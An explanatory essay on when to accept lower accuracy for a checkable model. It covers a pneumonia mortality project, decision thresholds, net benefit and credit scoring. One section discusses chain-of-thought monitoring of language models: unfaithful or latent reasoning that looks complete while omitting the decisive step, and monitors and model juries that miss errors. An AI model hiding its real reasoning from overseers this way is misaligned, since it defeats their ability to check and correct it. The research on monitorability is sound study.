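# When to accept lower accuracy for a model whose reasoning can be checked

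## Choosing between a more accurate model and one that can be checked

Hospitals, banks and public bodies use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will default. A computer fits each model to past records, producing anything from a short list of rules to a network of many thousands of numbers. Sometimes the most accurate model is one that nobody can read. The organisation must then choose between using it and accepting more wrong predictions from a model whose reasoning people or software can check.

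A research project on pneumonia in the United States faced this choice in the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One motive was to save money. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the average cost of inpatient care at 18 to 28 times that of outpatient care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate model was a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, but that the team judged it too risky for real patients. They chose logistic regression instead, an older and less accurate method that gives each fact about the patient a weight and adds up the weights.

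### The asthma rule

The team's doubts began with another program, which learned if-then rules from the same data. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This looked absurd, because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

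The records therefore showed how patients fared after treatment, but the project required predictions of how they would fare without it. Using a model to send asthma patients home because of this pattern would deprive them of the care that had produced it.

Testing the model on more patients from the same records could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care and the asthma rule held for them too. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) had already described the general weakness. All its data came from hospital inpatients, so anyone using the model to choose patients for home treatment had to assume that people who rarely died in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption is false for asthma patients. But Caruana points out that the asthma pattern would improve an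 insurer's forecast of deaths under normal care.

The team did not find the asthma rule in the neural network itself, but inferred that the network must have learned it because a less accurate model had. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, so the asthma rule was not the decisive objection. The logistic regression had the same flaw, and the repair there was to change one weight. The team was worried about what else the network might have learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might therefore rate them as safe to send home.

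Later work gave this worry some support. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the project's data, it associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspected the same cause. The project's researchers had not noticed either pattern in the 1990s, although they had readable models. So a readable model helps people find flaws, but it does not guarantee that they will. The case is also limited as evidence because no trial compared the network with the regression on real patients, and nobody knows how many deaths either would have caused or prevented.

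### What the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as a greater risk than a random patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one of the project's two datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the other, which held 14,199 inpatients of whom about 11% died, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

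These differences are examples of an accuracy gap, the difference in predictive performance between the best available model and one that is easier to check. The gap depends on which readable models anyone has tried. On the 14,199 inpatients, Caruana and colleagues' newer readable model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that more readable models are necessarily less accurate.

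The gap in accuracy also depends on how it is measured. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods, including a neural network and logistic regression, on the same 14,199 patients. They had each model pick out a given share of patients as likely survivors and counted how many of those died. For shares between 10% and 60%, the methods' error rates were all within 1% of each other. Even a difference that small can be large relative to the error rates themselves. When the models picked out about 30% of patients, all the error rates were below 1.5%, so a difference of half a percentage point would amount to a third or more of the deaths among the predicted survivors.

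A single accuracy figure also hides which errors a model makes. In this case a false negative is a patient whom the model rates as low-risk and who dies. A false positive is a patient whom it rates as high-risk and who survives, and who perhaps never needed the hospital bed. Ambrosino and colleagues told their program how many times worse a missed death was than a needless admission, and raised that number step by step:

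| Weight of a missed death against a needless admission | Share of 4,352 test patients classified correctly | Deaths missed, out of 451 | Survivors rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 422 | 18 |
| 10 | 73.6% | 88 | 1,063 |
| 30 | 44.6% | 15 | 2,395 |

The most accurate rules achieved this by rating almost every patient low-risk. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients rated low-risk, and the rules that met this target classified fewer than half of all patients correctly. An organisation considering a less accurate model therefore has to say which errors it would accept more of.

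The project also produced an argument for choosing the more accurate model. In 2005, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues tested eleven models on 686 patients, and a neural network again did best. They estimated how using it would affect care and costs, and concluded that even small improvements in prediction are likely to matter a great deal for a disease as common and expensive as pneumonia. The estimate rests on assumptions that they list and say need further study. If they are right, choosing the less accurate model also harms patients, who are harder to identify than an asthma patient wrongly sent home because of a model's prediction.

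### Reading a model and catching its errors

Logistic regression, short rule lists and the newer additive model that Caruana and colleagues used are transparent models, meaning a person can read the whole rule that turns inputs into a prediction. The additive model has one curve for each fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, and a few charts for pairs of facts. It adds up the values from these curves and charts to get a risk score. An expert who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero or redraw it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates such an edit, which gives asthma patients average risk. This is a cautious correction, since their true risk may well be above average.

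An opaque model has a rule too large or complicated to read. Neural networks are opaque, and so are boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The line between opaque and readable models is not sharp. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. Each term is readable, but they concede that experts cannot carefully examine them all, and they suggest showing a doctor only the terms that matter most for the patient.

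A readable model prevents harm only if someone acts on what they read. An overseer is the person or software that reviews a model's outputs and can stop or correct them. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the overseer detects and corrects before they do harm. The doctors at the project meeting did a related task: they caught a flaw in the rule itself, once, before it affected any patient. An admitting doctor instead reviews one risk score at a time, and may well have a different catch rate. Caruana and colleagues report no catch rate for either kind of checking.

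### Models that write out their reasoning

The pneumonia models turned a table of measurements into a number. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns text into text, and many such models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model's rule is a vast set of numerical weights that nobody can read. Those weights produce the chain of thought, which is easy to mistake for the rule itself.

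There are still reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce the next piece of text. A longer line of reasoning has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its steps from habit, or it may carry them out inside the network without writing them down, which is called latent reasoning. The text can then look harmless and complete even though the step that mattered is missing.

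People use "transparency" to mean a readable rule, a faithful explanation or monitorability, and it matters which they mean. A transparent model has a readable rule. Faithfulness is how far the stated reasons match what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. It cites an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The researchers' analysis of its internal activity showed that it had also used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size.

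A correct answer doesn't prove that the model's reasoning was sound. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares clinical language models to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student does well in multiple-choice exams but fails when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing. The neural network in the pneumonia project may also have relied on shortcuts of this kind.

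Monitorability is how well an overseer can use what a model shows to determine a specified fact about its behaviour, such as what influenced its answer. It depends on both the overseer and the model.

Each of these properties can occur without the others. Suppose a hospital publishes every weight in its logistic regression, but the admitting doctor sees only a percentage on a screen. The rule is readable, but the prediction comes without an explanation, so the doctor cannot tell whether asthma affected it.

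A model's stated reasons might contribute to its answer and still not help the overseer. The nearest documented case comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They asked DeepSeek-14B, a language model with public weights, to check pieces of code for security flaws. When they suppressed an internal signal linked to the written step "this is a vulnerability", the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the step contributed to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the whole text was faithful. A jury of three other language models then judged the analyses, using the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury's verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored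 53%. In one case, the jury accepted a fluent account of a memory error that could not have happened.

The same researchers also found that a model could be monitored without evidence that its written reasoning was faithful. They gave the model exam questions along with a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong options. A monitoring model correctly identified whether the claim had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. Seven attempts to trace the effect to a particular place inside the network failed, so it remains unknown whether the written reasons were faithful. The monitor may not have needed those reasons, since a simple check of the final answer did equally well. Where such a check is enough, an organisation gains nothing by accepting lower accuracy in exchange for readable reasoning.

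How much faithfulness an overseer needs is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's chain of thought may hold enough information to monitor the model in practice, even if it leaves things out. Barez and colleagues also favour using it for monitoring, but they object to stronger claims. They sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought with the help of a language model and found that 217 relied on the text as a true account of how the model works. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so, a small sample from a field where the mistake could be harmful.

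### What an answer requires

How much accuracy is it worth giving up for a model whose reasoning an overseer can check, and what must one know to answer?

Evaluators first need to measure the accuracy gap on the decision at hand, using the best known transparent model for comparison. To estimate the harm from that gap, they need the number of cases, how common the outcome is, and how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive. They also need to measure the share of errors overseers catch with and without access to the reasoning, because only the difference counts in favour of the checkable model. Reviewing the reasoning takes time, and overseers sometimes overturn correct answers. For language models, evaluators must also know how reliably the written text reveals the facts the overseer is looking for.

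A break-even calculation can combine these quantities. The hardest to estimate is the chance that a model contains a flaw that test data cannot reveal. The pneumonia team had measured its accuracy gap, and its clinicians had named a death rate they could tolerate, but the team knew of only one hidden flaw and could only guess how many more there were.

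## What a lost point of accuracy costs in medicine and lending

Most doctors would rather order an unnecessary biopsy than miss a cancer, and a bank loses far more on a defaulted loan than it earns on a repaid one. The harm from using a less accurate model therefore depends on which errors it adds and how high a predicted risk must be before people act, so the same accuracy gap can do a lot of harm in one organisation and none in another.

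### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the predicted probability at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, derived it for medical treatment in the 1970s, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Call B the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Call H the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. These are equal when

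p = H / (H + B)

Above that probability the doctor should treat. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 in 10, or 10%.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a preventive heart drug that lowers a patient's risk of a cardiac event by a tenth, but 1% of those who take it have a stroke or another serious side effect. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold for taking the drug is a 10% risk of a cardiac event, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. A drug that lowered the risk by a fifth would have a threshold of 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for the patient's own values. Someone who considers the side effect twice as bad as the cardiac event should take the first drug only above a 20% risk.

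*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the same rule in computer science from a table of four costs, one for each combination of prediction and outcome. Multiplying all four costs by ten does not change the threshold, so people who cannot put a price on a death can still set a threshold if they can say how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to prevent one. Elkan also points out that standard learning methods minimize the number of errors, which amounts to a threshold of 50% and is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. He recommends training the model on the data as they are, having it estimate probabilities, and applying the threshold afterwards.

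For some patients, no prediction could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. A predictive model is a kind of test, so a hospital loses nothing by using the less accurate model for patients outside the range between these two probabilities.

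### Net benefit

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a score for comparing models. Net benefit is the number of true positives per case minus the number of false positives per case, with the false positives weighted by the relative harm that the threshold implies. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The weight t / (1 − t) is the ratio of H to B. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one correct treatment. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding and treating 7 sick patients in every 100 without treating anyone unnecessarily.

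Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the threshold is 10%. The table compares an opaque model with three hypothetical transparent ones and with treating nobody.

| Option | True positives | False positives | Patients classified correctly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 80 | 180 | 80.0% | 0.060 |
| Transparent model that misses two more cases | 78 | 180 | 79.8% | 0.058 |
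| Transparent model with two more unnecessary treatments | 80 | 182 | 79.8% | 0.0598 |
| Transparent model that flags more patients | 82 | 190 | 79.2% | 0.0609 |
| Treating nobody | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |

The opaque model's net benefit is (80 − 180/9) / 1,000, or 0.060. The second model misses two more cases, which lowers its net benefit to 0.058. The difference is equivalent to 2 fewer true positives or 18 more unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients. The third model is as accurate as the second, but its two extra errors are unnecessary treatments, so its net benefit falls by only a ninth as much. The fourth model makes eight more errors than the opaque one but is still the better choice. Treating nobody gives the highest accuracy in the table but has a net benefit of zero.

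Net benefit can also hide differences that matter to a hospital. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes that two models can have equal net benefit with different numbers of true and false positives. In the example, a model with 78 true and 162 false positives would also score 0.060. It would treat 20 fewer patients than the opaque model and miss two more cases. A hospital short of beds might prefer that model, but it would be worse for the two patients whose cases it missed.

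Vickers and colleagues argue that in principle any improvement in net benefit is worth having, whether or not it is statistically significant. By that standard, even a gap of 0.002 matters. They compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes home, where it makes sense to take the one with the shorter average time even if the difference could be due to chance. This reasoning works when the options are otherwise alike. Here one model is also easier to check, so it matters whether the gap is real, and a test on 100 sick patients cannot reliably distinguish a model that finds 80 of them from one that finds 78. Vickers and colleagues do take a model's other drawbacks into account. If collecting its data requires an invasive procedure, they subtract that harm from its net benefit.

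### Decision curves

Doctors and patients may disagree about the threshold, so Vickers and Elkin proposed calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotting the results as a decision curve. The plot normally includes two lines for comparison, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody. The next table gives points on the decision curves of two hypothetical models for the same 1,000 patients.

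| Threshold | Opaque model: true / false positives | Transparent model: true / false positives | Net benefit, opaque | Net benefit, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 / 380 | 92 / 399 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 10% | 80 / 180 | 78 / 180 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 20% | 60 / 80 | 60 / 80 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 40% | 30 / 15 | 32 / 15 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

At a threshold of 10%, the transparent model yields the equivalent of two fewer true positives per 1,000 patients than the other model. At 20% the two do equally well, and at 40% the transparent model is better. A hospital could not have predicted these differences from the models' overall accuracy alone.

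Vickers and colleagues draw their curves for a hypothetical study of prostate biopsy only up to a risk threshold of 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of aggressive cancer before a biopsy. Below 2% or 3%, giving every man in the study a biopsy is better than using the model. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing an aggressive cancer.

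*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it correctly identified 414 of the malignant tumours and also flagged 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, which is worthwhile but perhaps less than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest.

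Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and consider it essential to report four things: the AUC, a plot comparing predicted with observed risks, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting on prediction models, also covers decision curves or net benefit.

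They advise against choosing a model by the share of patients it classifies correctly, because a model with wrong probabilities can score higher on this measure than one with the right probabilities. ADNEX, for example, had underestimated risk, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, it found more of the malignant tumours at the 10% threshold but classified a smaller share of women correctly, so a hospital choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse, uncorrected version.

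*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves. A decision curve assumes that doctors trust the predicted probability and act at the threshold implied by the relative harms of the two kinds of error. A cost curve uses whichever cutoff gives the lowest total harm. When a missed malignancy was counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best cutoff for the uncorrected ADNEX was 6% instead of 10%, because its predictions were too low. A hospital that can set its own cutoff from local data may find cost curves more useful.

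Neither method can correct for misleading records. In the pneumonia data, the asthma rule would have improved both a model's net benefit and its AUC.

### Why AUC can mislead

AUC depends on how a model ranks every sick patient against every healthy one, including comparisons that affect no decision. In the first example, the opaque model put 260 patients above the 10% threshold, of whom 80 were sick and 180 healthy. Suppose that, among these 260, it ranked the sick patient higher in 75% of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. A short transparent rule might select the same 260 patients but give them all a risk of 31%. AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so the rule scores 50% on these pairs. They make up 14,400 of the 90,000 pairs in the whole group, so the rule's AUC is 0.04 lower. Yet both models lead to the same treatments and have the same net benefit.

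A much smaller difference in AUC can do more harm. Suppose another transparent model moves two sick patients from just above the threshold to just below it, and each now ranks below ten more healthy patients. This reverses the order of 20 pairs of sick and healthy patients and lowers the AUC by about 0.0002, but the hospital now misses two more cases.

If the threshold were 20%, the short rule would do worse than the opaque model in the second table. It would still select all 260 patients, for a net benefit of 0.035, compared with 0.040 for the opaque model. It would also be a poor guide for a hospital that could treat only 100 of the 260.

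Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Financing of Debt Relief*, analyses this problem of limited capacity for American mortgage companies, which may have to buy back delinquent loans before they can modify them and cannot always afford to buy every loan worth modifying. In his model, AUC measures the average value of a ranking over every possible budget, provided that every loan is worth acting on. But a company has only one budget. Suppose it can afford 100 loans, and one model's top 100 includes 90 borrowers who would recover while another's includes 80. The first model is the better choice, even if the second has a higher AUC because it ranks the remaining borrowers better. This result is theoretical, and Bandyopadhyay does not test it with his data on 1.9 million opportunities to buy back loans.

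AUC also ignores whether the probabilities are right. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* describes a real comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) gave less accurate probabilities. A doctor cannot tell from these two facts which model to use.

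Developers can often correct a model's probabilities with a simple adjustment that leaves the ranking unchanged. An organisation should therefore adjust both models on its own data before comparing them. Otherwise it may blame transparency for a loss that comes from poor calibration, or miss a real loss because the opaque model is also poorly calibrated.

### A worked example in lending

Suppose a lender earns 500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5,000 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit from approving the loan is (1 − p) × 500 − p × 5,000. This is positive when p is below 500 / 5,500, or 9.1%.

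The lender is considering a transparent model that, per 10,000 applicants, would approve five more people who default and refuse 20 more who would have repaid. The defaults would cost 25,000 and the lost business 10,000, for a total of 35,000, or 3.50 per application. A lender with a million applications a year would lose 3.5 million.

These 25 extra errors lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. If all 25 were refusals of good borrowers, they would cost the lender 1.25 per application. If all 25 were approvals of borrowers who defaulted, they would cost 12.50 per application. The same loss of accuracy can cost ten times as much, depending on the mix of errors.

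The costs of errors are easy to get wrong. A widely used set of German credit data comes with a cost table that assigns 1 to refusing a good applicant, 5 to approving a bad one and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If the bank approves one good and one bad applicant and refuses one of each, it gains 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. If it instead approves four applicants who all repay, it gains 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the difference calculated using the table's costs is only 6.

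In that case the threshold is one sixth either way, so the mistake affects the totals but not the decisions. Counting lost profit twice would be a worse mistake, because it would change the decisions. If the lender in the example entered 500 as the gain from approving a good borrower and another 500 as the cost of refusing one, its threshold would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%. It would then approve applicants with a 15% risk of default, at an expected loss of 325 each.

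The cost of an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card fraud example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. A transparent model that makes its extra errors on small payments costs much less than one that makes them on large payments, even if both make the same number of errors.

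### What better credit models are worth

Credit scoring research has mostly reported AUC. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses as its baseline a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues. In that comparison, ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC (0.03 to 0.05). A few studies have tried to work out what such gains are worth.

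Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is money that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own model to estimate the risk. In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021), two economists at Spain's central bank, trained models on about 60,000 of nearly 75,000 loans from a large Spanish bank and predicted defaults for the rest. The models included Lasso, here a form of logistic regression that drops less useful inputs, and XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted tree ensembles. The economists then sorted the loans into risk groups that would meet a supervisor's requirements and applied the international capital formula to each group. The bank would have needed 12.4% to 17% less capital with XGBoost than with Lasso, depending on the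 type of loan.

The saving comes from the formula, in which required capital rises steeply with the probability of default when that probability is low, and more slowly as it increases. Lasso gave many loans nearly the same probability, about 1.5%. If a better model splits such a group into safer and riskier loans, the capital for the safer ones falls by more than the capital for the riskier ones rises. Total capital then falls even if the expected number of defaults stays the same.

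The capital saving benefits the bank but does not reduce its losses, and it leaves a smaller cushion if the model is wrong. If a bank must hold 80 million in capital against a billion in loans, a saving of 12.4% to 17% frees about 10 to 14 million. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it gains roughly 0.8 to 1.1 million a year, or only about 0.1% of the amount it has lent.

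Fraisse and Laporte (2021) got a different result with French data. In *Return on Investment on AI*, they built models of company defaults for six large banks, compared them with the usual combination of logistic regression and expert judgement, and put them through the tests that European supervisors use. Random forests failed. Boosted trees, the type that saved capital in Spain, led to higher capital requirements than having no internal model. Neural networks passed and in some cases lowered the requirement considerably, but for one bank a simple neural network raised the risk measure that determines capital, as a share of lending, by 15 percentage points. Fraisse and Laporte studied only company loans and deliberately used cautious estimates of default. A bank cannot assume that either the Spanish or the French result applies to its own loans.

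In *Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms* (2022), the Spanish economists Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez also tried to weigh the gain in accuracy against the difficulty of supervising a model. Using a public set of 120,000 loans, they scored each model for statistical, technological and market conduct risk. Market conduct risk includes bias and the ability to explain decisions. They weighted the scores by how often regulatory documents used words associated with each kind of risk. A higher total means the model is harder to supervise.

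| Model | AUC | Supervisory risk score for capital models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.802 | 14.2 |
| Single decision tree | 0.804 | 30.0 |
| Random forest | 0.842 | 38.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.853 | 28.3 |
| Neural network | 0.817 | 55.4 |

Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80. XGBoost gained about five points over it but had twice the risk score of Lasso. The neural network gained less and had the worst risk score. The researchers conclude that XGBoost offers the best balance. Their study gives a reason to reject the neural network, which was less accurate than XGBoost and harder to supervise.

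It is less helpful for choosing between XGBoost and Lasso, because the risk score is not in money or errors and so can't be subtracted from the gain in AUC. Some of the score's components are also weak substitutes for what a supervisor wants to know. To judge how easy a model is to interpret, the researchers timed SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It took 8 seconds for XGBoost and 2,000 for the neural network, but a fast explanation may still be wrong or hard to understand. Word counts from regulations measure how much regulators write about a topic, which may not match what a failure would cost.

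The Banque de France notes that a bank's senior managers must understand how its capital model works, and that the bank needs its supervisor's approval before changing it. Both requirements are harder to meet with a complex model that its developers update often.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the research organisation FinRegLab, compares XGBoost with logistic regression on the same American credit records and bank account data. XGBoost improved predictive accuracy by up to 2%. In simulations with cutoffs that mainstream lenders might use, this raised approval rates by up to 4%, and the increase was particularly large for people with recent payment problems. FinRegLab calculates that 4% more borrowers would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages a year in the United States.

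These are upper figures from a simulation, and no lender tested them on new applicants. The researchers could follow borrowers for only 12 months, and the pandemic affected their validation data. FinRegLab received funding for the study from two large lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. A 4% rise in approvals also doesn't mean a 4% rise in profit, because the expected profit from an applicant just inside the cutoff is close to zero. Some of the new loans would therefore be worth little to the lender, though they might be worth a great deal to the borrower.

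Profit also depends on how many people the lender refuses. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) compares a credit model that uses assessments written by people with one that uses ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The rewritten texts led to lower profit when the lender refused only the few applicants with the highest predicted risk. They led to higher profit once it refused more than 70, and the advantage was greatest at about 350 to 380 refusals. A lender would need to know its refusal rate to tell which version was better.

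Another weakness of estimates from past loans is that repayment records cover only people who received credit. If a new model would approve applicants whom lenders used to refuse, those records give little evidence of whether they would repay. The pneumonia team had much the same problem with patients whom no hospital had sent home.

The Spanish, French and FinRegLab studies all compare machine learning with some form of logistic regression. Their estimates therefore overstate the cost of insisting on transparency for a lender that can find a more accurate transparent model.

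### When people disagree about the costs

Often no single threshold is correct. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries proposed risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, compared with one and a half at 40%.

The parties can compare models without settling on one threshold, by agreeing on the range that a reasonable person might hold and calculating net benefit across it. Concrete questions help, such as how many biopsies someone would accept to find one cancer. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians' disagreement did not affect that comparison.

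The threshold matters when the curves cross. In the second table, the opaque model is better for someone with a threshold of 10% and the transparent one for someone with a threshold of 40%. More test data would not resolve this, because the two people disagree about how bad the errors are. But according to the table, neither would lose more than the equivalent of two true positives per 1,000 patients by accepting the other's choice, and they may decide that being able to check the model matters more.

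A hospital can also let the threshold vary from patient to patient if its model reports a probability, since a cautious patient and a bold one can act differently on the same 15% risk. A rule that outputs only "operate" or "do not operate" has one threshold built in. Transparent models can take either form, but a readable score is more useful when patients' preferences differ. Developers can also aim for clinical usefulness from the start, as *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) does.

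In lending, the people who bear the costs often don't set the threshold. The lender in the worked example counted a refused good borrower as a loss of 500, its forgone profit. Suppose the refusal also costs the borrower 1,000, perhaps because the only other loan available is more expensive. With the same decisions, the 25 extra errors would then cost 55,000 instead of 35,000. The threshold would also rise from 9.1% to 23.1%, and the lender would have to make loans on which it expects to lose money. Defaults harm borrowers too, and including that harm would lower the threshold again. A regulator and a bank can therefore disagree about whom to approve even when they accept the same predictions.

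The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In a 2022 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues describe the concern that the gains from machine learning in lending could be unequal. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier research on this point. One study of the mortgage market found that machine learning improved predictions and expanded credit overall, but could also widen the difference in interest rates between racial groups. Another found that profits and the number of people included varied greatly with the definition of fairness. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia recommends setting explicit fairness goals and discussing them with lenders, regulators and consumers. Choosing between two models therefore means calculating the costs of each separately for the groups concerned, since most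 of a transparent model's loss could fall on one group even if the average loss is small.

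## Finding transparent models among equally accurate ones

A hospital or lender can avoid this trade-off if it finds a transparent model about as accurate as the opaque one. The search has a reasonable chance of success because many different models often predict the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

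Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several kinds of model, including a readable one, on credit records from FICO, an American credit scoring company. They found that most were similarly accurate but relied on different facts about the borrower. Scrambling an outside risk score raised the loss (a measure of a model's errors) by 18% for boosted trees and by only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of their credit limit that borrowers were using raised the loss by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression.

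### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is close to the lowest in that class. For a class F and a tolerance θ,

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of cases it gets wrong, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set includes every model in the class that gets at most 21% wrong. Some researchers instead use a relative tolerance, which at 1% would include models that get up to 20.2% wrong.

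The choice of class matters as much as the tolerance. If F contains only short decision trees, the set consists of trees nearly as good as the best short tree, and a neural network might still beat them all. An analyst has to measure both transparent and opaque models against the same best loss to learn whether a transparent one can match an opaque one.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that when this ratio is large, a simple and accurate model is likely to exist, even if nobody has found it yet.

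### Why a simple model may be among them

They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a fraction r of the complex models is nearly optimal, the chance that at least one of m simple models is also nearly optimal is about 1 − (1 − r)^m. If r is 1%, 460 simple models give a 99% chance.

Real ratios are far smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for decision trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Even the ratios they describe as large were about 10^-37 percent, or one tree in 10^39. At that rate, random picks would almost never include a good model, so the argument holds only if simple models are spread among the complex ones more favorably than random picks would be.

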